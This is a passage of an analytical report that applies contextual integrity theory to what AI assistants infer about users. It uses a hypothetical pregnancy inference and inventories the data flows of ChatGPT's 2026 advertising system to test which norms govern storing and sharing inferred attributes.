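# Using contextual integrity to decide which inferred attributes an AI assistant may keep or share with advertisers and third parties

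## Contextual integrity and what an assistant infers

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced to legal scholars in 2004. According to the theory, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the legitimate norms of the social setting it belongs to, such as healthcare, friendship or shopping. Nissenbaum calls these settings contexts. Most academics who take up the theory accept it without criticism. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis found 151 law publications from 2019 onwards that mention it, only ten of which discuss it critically and prefer another framework.

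AI assistants such as ChatGPT are a hard case for any theory of privacy because they can infer things their users never told them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples: an assistant might infer a user's income from a question about a holiday, or a medical history from a question about medication. The company that runs the assistant has to decide which inferences the assistant may draw and keep, and which the company may share with advertisers or other third parties. If the company writes these decisions as a specification, the rules must be definite enough for engineers to implement and testers to check. Contextual integrity yields a definite rule in some cases but not in others.

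In a hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant what helps with nausea, how much folic acid (a vitamin doctors recommend in early pregnancy) a person should take, and what larger flats cost in her part of town. From these questions, the assistant infers that she is pregnant. She may be, or she may be asking for her pregnant sister. Her messages would be identical in either case, so the assistant can't determine from them whether its inference is true.

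Retailers were drawing this kind of conclusion well before chatbots. The American chain Target analysed its customers' purchases to find out which of them were pregnant. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) attributes part of the public's shock to the discovery that an ordinary department store could do this.

### The four theses

The same article sets out the theory as four theses, each of which builds on the one before.

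Under contextual integrity, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. An information flow is the passing of information about a person from one party to another. Nissenbaum chose the word "flow" because it is neutral, whereas "share" and "collect" carry assumptions. There is no presumption in favour of withholding information.

Under the second thesis, a flow of information is appropriate if it conforms to the informational norms of its context, or at least does not violate them. An informational norm is a written or unwritten rule about who may pass what information about whom, to whom, and on what conditions. Such norms explain why people are angry when a good friend reveals the details of their troubled marriage, and why few people ask colleagues what they earn. Norms can also require disclosure, as when a landlord expects to see a tenant's finances or the tax office expects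 to know a taxpayer's earnings. Each context has its own roles, activities, kinds of information and purposes. Nissenbaum now regards the purposes as the essence of a context and admits that she underplayed them in earlier work.

*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) argues that a technology is not itself a context, since people use the internet to bank, worship and look up symptoms under the norms of banking, worship and medicine. The same is true of an assistant. The user in the example asked a health question and a housing question in the same chat window, but the two do not fall under one set of norms merely because one company answered both.

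The third thesis concerns the form of a norm. A complete norm has five parameters:

- the subject, the person whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information may pass, such as consent, confidentiality or legal duty.

A description of an information flow must identify the actors by role, such as "doctor" rather than "person A", because the norm depends on the training and obligations that come with the role. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) require values for all five parameters when reviewing any practice, including ad targeting. They consider a description that omits one incomplete and ambiguous.

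A referral between doctors shows how changing one parameter of an information flow can breach a norm. A physician sends a patient's test results to a specialist, in confidence, so that the specialist can treat the patient, and nobody objects. If only the recipient changes, from the specialist to a marketing company, the physician has breached a norm of healthcare. (In Nissenbaum's 2011 version, the physician sells the records, which changes the transmission principle as well as the recipient.) Changing only the transmission principle can also breach a norm, as when the specialist buys the results. The information type matters too, since patients discuss their physical condition with a doctor but not their salary, as Zimmer (2005) observes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. And if the physician sends the file of the patient's sister by mistake, the subject is wrong and the specialist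 should not read it.

Contextual integrity may need more than five parameters. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, has pressed for a sixth, use, because American privacy rules for health and financial data refer to it constantly. Nissenbaum was coming to accept the idea by 2019. Use matters for advertising because a company can exploit what it knows about a user without sharing it with anyone.

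Norms can be bad or out of date, so under the fourth thesis a new practice that breaches an established norm is only presumed to be a violation. The analyst then compares the practice with the norm in three respects: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and the purposes of the context. The appeal to purposes sets the theory apart. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. This is a reason for medical confidentiality beyond sparing the individual embarrassment. The same purposes can also count against a patient's wishes, as when a physician reports a contagious disease to public health officials.

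Nissenbaum is critical of targeted advertising. Building profiles from people's online behaviour serves the advertising networks, arguably at the expense of the people profiled. Researchers have found discrimination by sex and race in the results, and there is growing evidence that the practice lowers the trust in online commerce that the marketplace needs.

The comparison starts by presuming in favor of the established norm, because Nissenbaum takes such a norm to be a settled compromise among many interests. Nissenbaum concedes that critics may call this naive, because powerful people have a large say in which practices become established. Diamantis, a law professor, has a more practical worry about the fourth thesis, which lets a company defend a suspect flow by arguing that it advances the purposes of the context. In court the company will usually have the better-paid advocates, so even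 a judge who applied the theory in good faith would let protection shrink over many cases. This prediction about courts does not refute the theory, but it also applies to specifications, because the people who write them generally work for the company with an interest in the flow.

There may also be no norm for a given flow. Zimmer's summary quotes an early statement by Nissenbaum that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". Engelmann and Nissenbaum say more cautiously that norms do not cover every possible flow, so whether a particular flow is appropriate may be indeterminate. The two statements are compatible because an arena can have norms without having one for every case. A specification should still plan for flows that no norm covers.

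### Secrecy, and notice and consent

Under contextual integrity, the user who asks about folic acid has so far given up no privacy, because she wanted an answer and the assistant could not give one without her question. If privacy were secrecy, every disclosure would reduce it, including hers, and people would constantly have to trade privacy for convenience or health.

Notice and consent is the more serious rival, since American privacy law still rests largely on it. A company publishes its practices, users accept them or go elsewhere, and almost any practice is then allowed. Nissenbaum objected in 2011 that notice cannot properly inform users, because a policy that describes every information flow is too long to read and understand, while a short one leaves out details that would have changed a reader's mind. Medical consent works tolerably well even though patients sign the forms without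 grasping the risks. Nissenbaum's explanation is that patients are really trusting the years of training, certification and professional codes behind the form, and online services have little to match these.

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the argument to assistants. A later use of medical information can cross a contextual boundary even if the user volunteered the information while seeking advice and had turned on a memory feature. Consent is still part of the theory, as one transmission principle among many.

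Engineers who apply contextual integrity often return to the older ideas. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) examined nine works that apply the theory to language models, the kind of AI system behind these assistants. Eight of them departed from the first thesis. They measured leaks of "sensitive" data, the amount of data shared, or breaches of law, rather than whether a flow fitted the norms of its context.

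### Memory and inference

An inferred attribute is a claim about a user that the system concluded and the user did not state. Memory consists of stored facts taken from what the user said. Monteiro and colleagues describe the relation between them as two hops. The system first extracts explicit facts from the user's messages, then derives further attributes from those facts using general knowledge about people. In the pregnancy case, the extracted facts are that the user asked about nausea, folic acid and larger flats. The system infers the pregnancy in the second hop, which depends on knowing what sort of person tends to ask about those things together.

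In the false version, the system extracts the facts correctly and errs only in its conclusion, provided it words those facts carefully. "Asked about nausea" is accurate in both versions, but "suffers from nausea" is already an inference, and it is wrong if the sister is the one with nausea.

Some research systems are designed to keep observations separate from inferences. The system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) builds a profile from screenshots, files and notifications. It stores observations as factual records and propositions as inferences, each with a confidence score. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user has an invitation and 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit.

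OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* uses "memory" both for details that users asked the assistant to save and, since April 2025, for "insights" that ChatGPT gathers from past chats. OpenAI has also described a process called dreaming, in which ChatGPT curates memories from the chat history in the background, without an instruction to remember. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96 per cent of them without a user's request, and 52 per cent contained psychological insights about the user. Dash also found that 84 per cent were directly grounded in what the user had provided. Still, a rule that covered everything the product calls "memory" would treat many inferences as if users had stated them, so a specification has to mark each stored claim as stated or inferred.

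### The pregnancy inference as a flow

The five parameters can help compare the user's questions with what an advertiser might later receive. The table assumes that the company sells the inference itself.

| Parameter | The user's questions | The inference, passed to an advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user; in the false version, her sister | The user, in both versions |
| Sender | The user | The company that runs the assistant |
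| Recipient | The company that runs the assistant | A seller of baby goods |
| Information type | Nausea, a vitamin, the price of flats | Pregnancy |
| Transmission principle | In return for an answer | For payment, to choose which ads she sees |

In the true version, four of the five values have changed, and any one of those changes could breach a norm. Which norm applies is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on whether the norms for raw messages also cover what a company infers from them.

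The right-hand column is identical in the two versions. Truth is not one of the parameters, so checking this flow against a norm about pregnancy gives the same verdict whether or not the user is pregnant. Contextual integrity does apply to this particular mistake, because the system treated the wrong person as the subject, as the physician did with the sister's file. But many wrong inferences don't involve a mistaken subject. If the user had been writing a novel, no one would be pregnant, so there would be no correct subject to identify. The falsity would then count only under the fourth thesis, as a harm to someone's interests or to the purposes of the context.

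It can also be unclear who the sender is, particularly when the assistant acts for the user through a third-party tool, such as a booking system for flat viewings. If the assistant mentions the pregnancy to that service, it is not obvious whether the user or the company has disclosed it. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) records a June 2026 discussion, with Nissenbaum on the panel, in which participants raised this difficulty about agents in general.

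### Points of control and kinds of complaint

A company can govern an inference when the system draws it (generation), while the system keeps it (retention), and when the company or the assistant passes it on (transmission). This division comes from Monteiro and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, who asked ChatGPT users about inferences from their own chats. The company can set each control independently. It could have the assistant answer the folic acid question without concluding anything about pregnancy. It could allow the conclusion during one conversation, so that the assistant can mention which foods to avoid, and then delete it. Or it could keep the conclusion for later conversations but never release it to an advertiser or a third-party tool.

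Contextual integrity applies most easily to transmission, since a flow is by definition a passage of information between parties. When an assistant infers something from messages the company already holds, no information has obviously passed to anyone. The theory applies to generating or retaining an inference only if the inference counts as new information that the company has acquired about the user without being told it.

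Monteiro and colleagues also sort complaints about inferences and match each kind to a remedy. Misrepresentation is an inference that gives a false or distorted picture of the user, which they would correct or retract during retention. Exposure is an accurate inference that reveals something the user wanted hidden. They would limit what the system may infer, and otherwise restrict where the inference can go. Secondary use is the use of information for a purpose other than the one it was shared for, and they want the user's approval for each recipient and each purpose.

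If the user is pregnant and has told nobody, an advertisement for prams on a shared family computer is exposure, and the sale that led to it is secondary use. If she is not pregnant, her first complaint is misrepresentation. Correcting the assistant's record remedies this only if she finds the mistake before the company passes it on, since a later correction does not change the advertiser's record. She may also have a complaint about secondary use. Monteiro and colleagues reserve that term for accurate inferences, but she asked her questions to help her sister and the company used them to sell advertising, so their purpose changed even though the conclusion was wrong.

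## Listing the flows: what advertisers and other third parties can learn

The table in the last section assumed that a company sells an advertiser its conclusion that a user is pregnant. But OpenAI states in *Ads in ChatGPT*, a set of answers for users, that it never sells their data to advertisers and never gives advertisers their chats or memories. An inventory that recorded only deliberate transfers of profiles would therefore be nearly empty for ChatGPT. It would miss what an advertiser can learn about a user from the ad that brought her to its website, and what OpenAI can learn about her from what she does there.

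A specification has to begin with a list of flows, because checking a flow against a norm requires knowing who passes what information to whom. ChatGPT is a good example because OpenAI documents its advertising in some detail and outsiders have tested parts of it.

### Changes during 2026

An inventory of these flows needs to state the date and country it covers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing ads on 9 February to logged-in adults in the United States who used the Free plan or Go, a low-cost subscription. At that time, advertisers received totals such as views and clicks. By 11 August, OpenAI had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, announced that advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa could buy ads directly.

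An inventory of flows made in February would lack those added as ads expanded to new countries. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that logged-out users first saw ads on 23 April, and that OpenAI first told American users in a privacy policy of 30 April that it may receive data about their purchases from advertisers. In May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced a self-service Ads Manager and described recently launched tools that report purchases and sign-ups back to OpenAI. By July, advertisers could upload lists of their customers, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds custom-audience targeting to ChatGPT Ads with minimum of 25,000 users* (2026).

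The user's country matters because OpenAI does not yet offer personalized ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a version of the system that fits this restriction. That version picks ads by current topic, general location and device type, and uses earlier activity only if the user opts in. So the same three questions about nausea, folic acid and flats can start different flows in Berlin and in Chicago.

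### How ChatGPT selects an ad

The system first decides whether to show an ad. Subscribers to Plus and higher plans see none, and neither do accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to people under 18. OpenAI identifies some of these accounts by predicting age from signs such as the times of day a person uses ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss, so the later steps can depend on an inferred attribute. OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive topics, including personal health.

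It then looks for candidates using "context hints", in which advertisers describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reports on two ads that the news site 404 Media bought to test the system. In its hint, the site asked for people discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT itself, or current technology and AI. Hints guide the matching but are not exact-match keywords, so an advertiser can't be certain which conversations its ad will reach.

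EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes part of how ChatGPT ads are selected. The system turns the context of a conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. It uses these to retrieve possible matches, while a language model interprets the chat and nominates ads. The system need not record "this user is pregnant" to show a pregnant user an ad for prams, because the embedding of her questions may be close to that of the ad. A specification that governed only stored claims about users would not cover this step, even though the resulting ad treats her as pregnant.

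The user's settings determine what other information the system uses. If ad personalization is off, it uses her current chat thread and basic context such as language and general location. If personalization is on, it can also use past chats, memory, and the ads she has clicked or hidden. Her settings page then lists the "topics" behind her ads, which amount to a small advertising profile.

Under OpenAI's exclusion for health, no ad should appear beside the folic acid question. An ad can appear beside the question about larger flats, and if personalization is on, the earlier health question may be among the signals used to choose it. OpenAI describes the exclusion to users as a rule about where ads appear. It doesn't say whether a health chat can influence an ad beside a later, ordinary chat, so anyone compiling an inventory would have to ask the engineers.

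If several ads are eligible, an auction decides between them. The advertisers' edition of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls it a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose a removal firm bids $5 per click with a relevance of 0.4, and a pram seller bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The pram seller wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays $2.50. If the system had rated the user as less likely to want a pram and lowered that ad's relevance to 0.6, the removal firm would have won. The system's guess about the user therefore affects both which ad she sees and what the advertiser pays.

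Advertisers can also buy ChatGPT ads through outside software. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers use Magnite's and PubMatic's products to set budgets, place bids and upload ads. OpenAI's system still controls delivery, so the arrangement does not by itself require OpenAI to share the conversation with either company.

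### Aggregate reports

After an ad runs, the advertiser sees how many views, clicks and conversions (such as purchases and sign-ups) it got and what they cost. The counts of views and clicks update about every 15 minutes. OpenAI states that advertisers never receive a user's name, email address, precise location, IP address or sensitive information.

Totals can still reveal a fact about one person if the audience is small enough. The computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova demonstrated this on Facebook in *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (2010). She chose targeting criteria that together matched only one person, then ran several campaigns, each adding a different guess about something that person had hidden, such as their age or sexual orientation. Only the campaign with the right guess accumulated views, so she learned the hidden fact even though Facebook reported only totals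 to her.

The same trick would be much harder on ChatGPT. Context hints are too loose to single anyone out, and a campaign aimed at an uploaded list needs at least 25,000 matched users. An attacker could pad a list with thousands of accounts that hardly anyone uses, but collecting them would be laborious. An ordinary advertiser on ChatGPT learns far more from a user's click than from the report.

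### What a click discloses

When a user clicks an ad in ChatGPT, the web address that takes her to the advertiser's website can carry two labels. The advertiser writes the first, a tracking parameter such as "campaign=newborn", which is the same for everyone who clicks that ad. OpenAI adds the second, a reference to the click called oppref, according to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*. The website can record both labels, and if the user then logs in or gives a delivery address, the advertiser can attach them to her name.

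Even if OpenAI never gives advertisers her name, as it says, an advertiser can therefore still end up with a named person and a fairly good guess about her. The accuracy of the guess depends on the audience. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT has a million users in a city and 5 per cent of them, or 50,000, are pregnant. The system shows the pram seller's ad to 40,000 users, of whom 24,000, or 60 per cent, are pregnant and the rest are not. If 2 per cent of each group click, the seller gets 480 visitors who are pregnant and 320 who are not.

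Before the click, the seller's best estimate of the chance that any one of these 800 people was pregnant was 5 per cent. Afterwards it is 480 divided by 800, or 60 per cent. The seller learns from the click only that the person was in the audience OpenAI selected, because the example assumes that clicking is unrelated to pregnancy within that audience. If pregnant users were more likely to click, the estimate would be higher. It would be *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the pregnant share of the audience and *r* is the click rate of pregnant users divided by that of the others. If pregnant users clicked twice as often, the estimate would be 75 per cent.

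The seller needs a rough idea of the 60 per cent figure, which OpenAI's reports do not include. The seller can estimate it, though, having written the hint and being able to check how many earlier visitors from the same ad registered a due date. A hint such as "people furnishing a home" would reach a much more mixed audience. If 6 per cent of that audience were pregnant, a click would change the estimate by one percentage point, and few people would call that a disclosure.

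This flow is hard to describe in the terms of contextual integrity. OpenAI has not told the seller anything about this user. She conveys the information herself by following a link whose meaning she can't see, so it is hard to say whether she or OpenAI is the sender. It is also hard to name a transmission principle, since she can hardly have agreed to tell the seller something she doesn't know she is telling. In the false version, where she is shopping for her sister, she is one of the 320.

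### The measurement pixel

OpenAI gives advertisers a pixel to measure whether people who click on an ad go on to buy. The pixel is a piece of code that an advertiser installs on its own website, and it reports events there to OpenAI. Although this information flows from the advertiser to OpenAI, it belongs in the inventory because OpenAI could use it to draw further inferences about users.

OpenAI's *JavaScript Pixel*, a guide for web developers, describes code that measures events after someone clicks an ad in ChatGPT, such as viewing a product, placing an order or scheduling an appointment. An advertiser can attach the visitor's city, postal code and hashed email address. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from the original, and the same address always produces the same string. If OpenAI hashes its account holders' email addresses in the same way, it can match the visitor to an account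 without receiving the address itself from the advertiser. Consent is set to granted by default unless the website changes the setting or finds a stored refusal. Events are also included in "future user-level personalization" by default, but developers can exclude them.

OpenAI has also automated the matching. When this feature is on, the pixel detects customer details that visitors type into forms, hashes them in the browser and sends the hashes with the event. OpenAI made the feature the default for new pixels and said it would turn it on for existing ones on 17 August 2026 unless advertisers opted out. OpenAI says it receives no raw customer information this way.

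An outside investigation in September, *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026), found a wider flow. Buchodi recorded the traffic from a phone and compared it with several months of traffic from 936 advertisers' pixels. ChatGPT creates an identifier tied to the user's account and stores it in the browser as a cookie that lasts a year. When the user later visits a website with the pixel, the browser sends OpenAI this cookie as soon as it loads the pixel, even if the user never clicked an ad. On Buchodi's phone, 12 commercial websites, including Wayfair and HelloFresh, sent OpenAI the same identifier. People who use ChatGPT without logging in also get a cookie, which is linked to their device.

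Besides form entries, the pixel also read the text of pages and the internal channel through which a website passes data to its analytics tools, which was the largest source of email addresses. Details that the pixel gathered by itself appeared in 685 events, compared with 255 for details that advertisers supplied. Email addresses and names were hashed, but postal codes went to OpenAI in readable form. The code has a blocklist for medical history and diagnoses, among other things, but OpenAI still received a page address that named a medical condition and others from a debt service and a form for people starting a lawsuit.

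Buchodi asked OpenAI why its cookie policy lists this cookie under analytics, and whether users who accept analytics but refuse marketing still receive it. OpenAI's support team replied that it would share the observations internally, but answered neither question. Every token Buchodi decoded recorded consent to analytics, which suggests that refusing only marketing does not stop the cookie.

These findings come from one investigator, Buchodi, who observed the cookie in Chrome on Android, did not test Chrome on desktop computers, and notes that browsers on iPhones block it. Only about one ChatGPT session in five produced the token that sets the cookie. The investigation establishes that OpenAI can connect a visit to an advertiser's website with a ChatGPT account, but not that OpenAI uses the visit to choose ads or to infer anything about the user. OpenAI's documentation, which describes personalization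 as the default, is better evidence that it may do so.

### Uploaded customer lists

An advertiser can also upload the email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers of people it already knows, and OpenAI matches these with its users. The advertiser can then show an ad only to the people on the list, exclude them from seeing it, or raise or lower its bid to reach them. Cox found that the Ads Manager accepts raw email addresses and phone numbers as well as hashed ones. Meta's system hashes raw data on upload, but OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked whether it did the same. A spokesperson told the site that OpenAI deletes the uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours.

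Cox gives 25,000 entries as the minimum list size for showing ads. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* gives a stricter minimum of 25,000 matched users, which leaves out invalid entries and people without ChatGPT accounts. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people. OpenAI does not show advertisers which individuals matched. It also tells them to avoid using lists in campaigns aimed at Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

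The minimum size protects individuals from being singled out, as Korolova's target was, but it does little to protect a large group whose members share an attribute. A list of 30,000 patients of a chain of fertility clinics would meet the minimum, although other rules might forbid it. OpenAI would also learn something about each person it matched to the list, since advertisers name every list they upload. Deleting the file would not undo this, because the matched audience stays in the Ads Manager for later campaigns.

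An advertiser can combine a customer list with context hints. A supermarket could upload a list of its loyalty-card members and add a hint about preparing for a baby. If a member clicks the ad and then signs in to her loyalty account, the supermarket learns that she has probably been asking ChatGPT about babies. It can add this to her name and years of purchase records, whereas Target's analysts had only purchases to work from.

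### Marketing partners, sponsored agents and outside tools

OpenAI also advertises itself on other companies' websites, and for this it does send out data about individuals. OpenAI states that it gives selected social networks and advertising platforms identifiers, such as a cookie number, an IP address or a hashed email address, and some basic facts, such as whether the person signed up for the free plan. It does not share conversations or uploaded files, and users can opt out. The recipient mainly learns that this person uses ChatGPT, which is harmless for most people. The flow still needs its own line in the inventory, because a promise about what advertisers in ChatGPT receive does not cover the platforms where OpenAI is the advertiser.

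In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad (*Reimagining advertising with AI*). OpenAI says that, for messages to advertisers in general, the advertiser sees only what the user sends it directly. If a pregnant user tells a pram seller's agent when her baby is due, she has stated the fact herself and knows whom she is telling. But the agent looks much like the assistant she was just talking to, so she may tell it things she would not type into a shop's contact form.

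To use a third-party tool, the assistant has to send it some information. OpenAI's US privacy policy of April 2026 names "search and shopping providers" among the parties to whom it discloses personal data, according to PPC Land. What the provider learns depends on how the assistant words its request. If a user wants to view larger flats, the assistant could ask a booking service for two bedrooms in her part of town. It could also ask for a ground-floor flat "suitable for a couple expecting a baby", which would disclose its inference along with the name and phone number on her booking. No advertiser on ChatGPT receives anything so explicit. The inventory should therefore record the text of these requests as well as the names of the services.

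### Other companies' assistants

ChatGPT's arrangement, in which one company runs both the assistant and the ad system, is one of several. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose what people see on its social networks, so a question to the assistant can lead to an ad on one of those networks. Google first brought ads to AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024). Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point, and Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Anthropic's February 2026 Super Bowl commercial as a swipe at OpenAI.

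| Company | Stated position on ads | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Conversations with Meta AI help to select ads and posts on its apps | Announced October 2025 |
| Google | Ads in AI Overviews | Announced October 2024 |
| Anthropic | No ads in its assistant, Claude | February 2026 |
| DeepAI | Ads below replies, generated from the user's prompt and the product; brands do not receive the messages | March 2026 |

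DeepAI, a smaller chatbot that works with outside ad brokers, has the least orderly flows of the four. For The Capitol Forum's *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026), a reporter posing as a 12-year-old entered 52 prompts about subjects such as health, religion and immigration status, and ads followed 45 of them. In one prompt that drew an ad, the reporter posed as a 12-year-old girl who had tested positive on a pregnancy test and asked what to do next.

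Inquiries did not establish who served these ads. DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, confirmed that the company works with the brokers Koah and Thrad, but said that Thrad had not served the examples he was shown. Koah also denied serving them. Many of the ads were for Audible, which belongs to Amazon, and Amazon said that unauthorized third parties had created them. Baragona explained that a system writes each ad in near real time by combining the prompt with the product. Some company's software must therefore have processed the supposed child's words, but none of those asked would say which company's. An analyst describing this flow could not name the recipient, so the description would be incomplete.

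DeepAI's privacy policy lets third-party advertisers use cookies and device identifiers to track people on its site and across the web. A company can keep a promise not to give brands users' messages and still allow this tracking. Advertisers can also still learn about users from the ads they click. An ad written to fit one prompt about a pregnancy test selects its audience far more precisely than the pram seller's ad, with its 60 per cent.

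### A flow inventory for the pregnancy example

Suppose the user is in the United States, is on the Free plan and leaves personalization on. A pram seller advertises on ChatGPT and has installed the pixel. The user clicks its ad, buys a pram, and later asks the assistant to book flat viewings. The inventory then has nine lines.

| Flow | From and to | What passes | What the recipient can conclude |
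|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | User to OpenAI | Nausea, folic acid, larger flats | That she is pregnant |
| Ad selection | Within OpenAI | Current chat, past chats, memory, ad history | That a pram ad is relevant to her |
| Ad on the screen | OpenAI to the user and anyone beside her | An ad for prams | That ChatGPT associates her with babies |
| Report | OpenAI to the seller | Total views, clicks and sales | Almost nothing about her |
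| Click and purchase | User to the seller | Campaign label, click reference, then her name and address | That she is probably pregnant |
| Pixel | Seller's website to OpenAI | Page address, purchase, hashed email address, perhaps the cookie | That she bought a pram |
| Customer list | Seller to OpenAI | Her email address, among at least 25,000 matched users if the list is to receive ads | That she is on the seller's list |
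| Marketing data | OpenAI to advertising platforms | Cookie number, hashed email address, her plan | That she uses ChatGPT |
| Booking request | Assistant to the booking service | Whatever the assistant writes | That she is pregnant, if the request mentions it |

The list includes ad selection, although it is not strictly a flow since nothing leaves OpenAI, because the company uses her health question commercially at this step. Only Datta's proposed sixth parameter would capture that use.

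All nine lines would be the same if she had bought the pram for her sister. The pixel reports the purchase to OpenAI, where it looks like confirmation that she is pregnant. If OpenAI uses such events for personalization, as the pixel's default setting allows, she will probably see more ads for baby goods, and each one she clicks will reinforce the mistaken inference. The seller has no reason to correct the inference, because it sold a pram either way.

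## Finding the norm that applies to an inferred attribute

The inventory at the end of the last section has separate columns for what passes between two parties and what the recipient can conclude from it, because the two often differ. The user asks about a vitamin and the price of flats, and OpenAI can conclude that she is pregnant. Most people care little who knows that they take vitamins but a good deal more who knows that they are pregnant. The company may do nearly anything with its conclusion if the norms for vitamins apply, but very little if the norms for pregnancy do.

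### Why an inference needs its own norm

Nissenbaum compares data to a food chain, in which analysts make higher-order data out of lower-order data much as predators feed on the animals below them. The practice is older than machine learning. In the 1980s, American officials could match a list of welfare recipients with a list of federal employees to find people who claimed welfare while on the federal payroll, although neither list recorded any fraud.

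Companies usually assume that they may freely use what they infer about customers, and Nissenbaum traces this assumption to three premises. The first is that customers provide data in exchange for a service, which entitles the company to the data. The second is that data are property, so a company can sell what it holds or obtain more by buying another company. The third is that a company takes nothing from anyone when it reasons about data it lawfully holds, because people are free to think about what they know. On these premises, the rules for the raw data also cover whatever the company infers from them. An insurer that bought a fitness-tracking company could treat its prediction of a customer's heart disease no more carefully than the step counts used to make it.

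Nissenbaum holds that a flow has to conform to the norms for the type of information that flows, whatever reasoning produced that information. She adopts neither the previous rule nor its common-sense opposite, that if purchases of vitamins and toiletries reveal a pregnancy, a store should handle records of them as carefully as a record of pregnancy. Her analogy is a fertilizer bomb. Its ingredients are harmless enough for farmers to buy, but nobody would defend the bomb on that ground. Governments can also restrict the ingredients, and in 2011 the American government proposed a register of people who buy large amounts of ammonium nitrate. Similarly, Americans treated Social Security numbers casually until the numbers became a tool for identity fraud.

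Sexual orientation is a harder case, because the inference can stay within the company. Facebook can infer that a user is gay from the user's position in a network of friends. Suppose that, under the prevailing norm, Facebook may learn a user's orientation only if the user posts it. Nissenbaum argues that the norm still applies when Facebook learns it another way, whether by analysis or from a data broker. A user can be appalled by the inference even if she accepts that Facebook has a list of her friends.

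This argument bears on a difficulty raised at the start of the report, that no information obviously passes to anyone when an assistant draws a conclusion from messages the company already holds. If Facebook can breach a norm merely by working out a user's orientation, the inference must count as information Facebook has newly acquired. On that reading, a specification can apply contextual integrity to making an inference as well as to sharing it. This reading can be challenged, since a neighbour who notices that someone looks pregnant has hardly violated her privacy. But the neighbour can't help noticing, whereas a company chooses whether to run the analysis.

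### Invented labels and meaningless signals

Pregnancy and sexual orientation had names and norms long before computers predicted them, but many advertising categories did not. For example, data brokers label older, less educated people of low net worth who live in the country "rural everlasting". People don't tell their friends that they belong to this group, so no established norm determines who may know it. Nissenbaum nevertheless sees little difference in privacy terms between this label and a diagnosis of heart disease, because both pick people out for special treatment. The diagnosis may bring preventive care or a higher insurance premium, and the label may affect which discounts a person sees.

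A specification should judge a label by whom it picks out and how the company treats them. Otherwise a company could evade a rule against inferring pregnancy by creating a segment called "home nesters" for users who have recently asked about both folic acid and larger homes. Many of these users would be pregnant, and advertisers would soon learn this from their sales. A user who asked on her sister's behalf also couldn't get the label corrected, because she would meet its definition even though she isn't pregnant.

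Software may not need a label to group people. Nissenbaum notes that machine learning can group them by how susceptible they are to a particular treatment, without any concept that describes the group. ChatGPT's ad selection comes close to this when it matches a conversation to an ad by comparing lists of numbers.

Data primitives, Nissenbaum's term for data such as mouse clicks, GPS coordinates and motion-sensor readings, are at the bottom of the food chain. She considers them the most serious problem for her theory, because norms concern things that people understand, like a diagnosis or a salary, rather than electrical pulses. A manufacturer of lighting and heating controls for large buildings insisted that it could not design for privacy because its sensors recorded only temperature, light and movement, even though someone could use those readings to work out where people were in the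 building. Nissenbaum admits that contextual integrity cannot be used to judge whether the flow of such signals respects privacy until somebody interprets them.

An assistant's logs can contain similar data, such as the hour a user writes and how long she pauses between messages. A list of forbidden inferences would not stop a company from collecting these signals. Nissenbaum suggests that companies open to inspection any practice that turns low-level data into something meaningful, especially if stricter norms apply to the result. She does not specify what inspection would involve. She was also working with colleagues to add the origin of information to the theory, for cases where the type of information no longer gives enough protection.

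### Choosing a setting to compare

Even if the norms for pregnancy apply, identifying the inferred attribute as pregnancy only narrows the choice of norm, because those norms differ between the clinic, the workplace, the family and the shop. A woman may tell her doctor that she is pregnant long before she tells her employer, and she may tell a department store herself by opening a gift registry.

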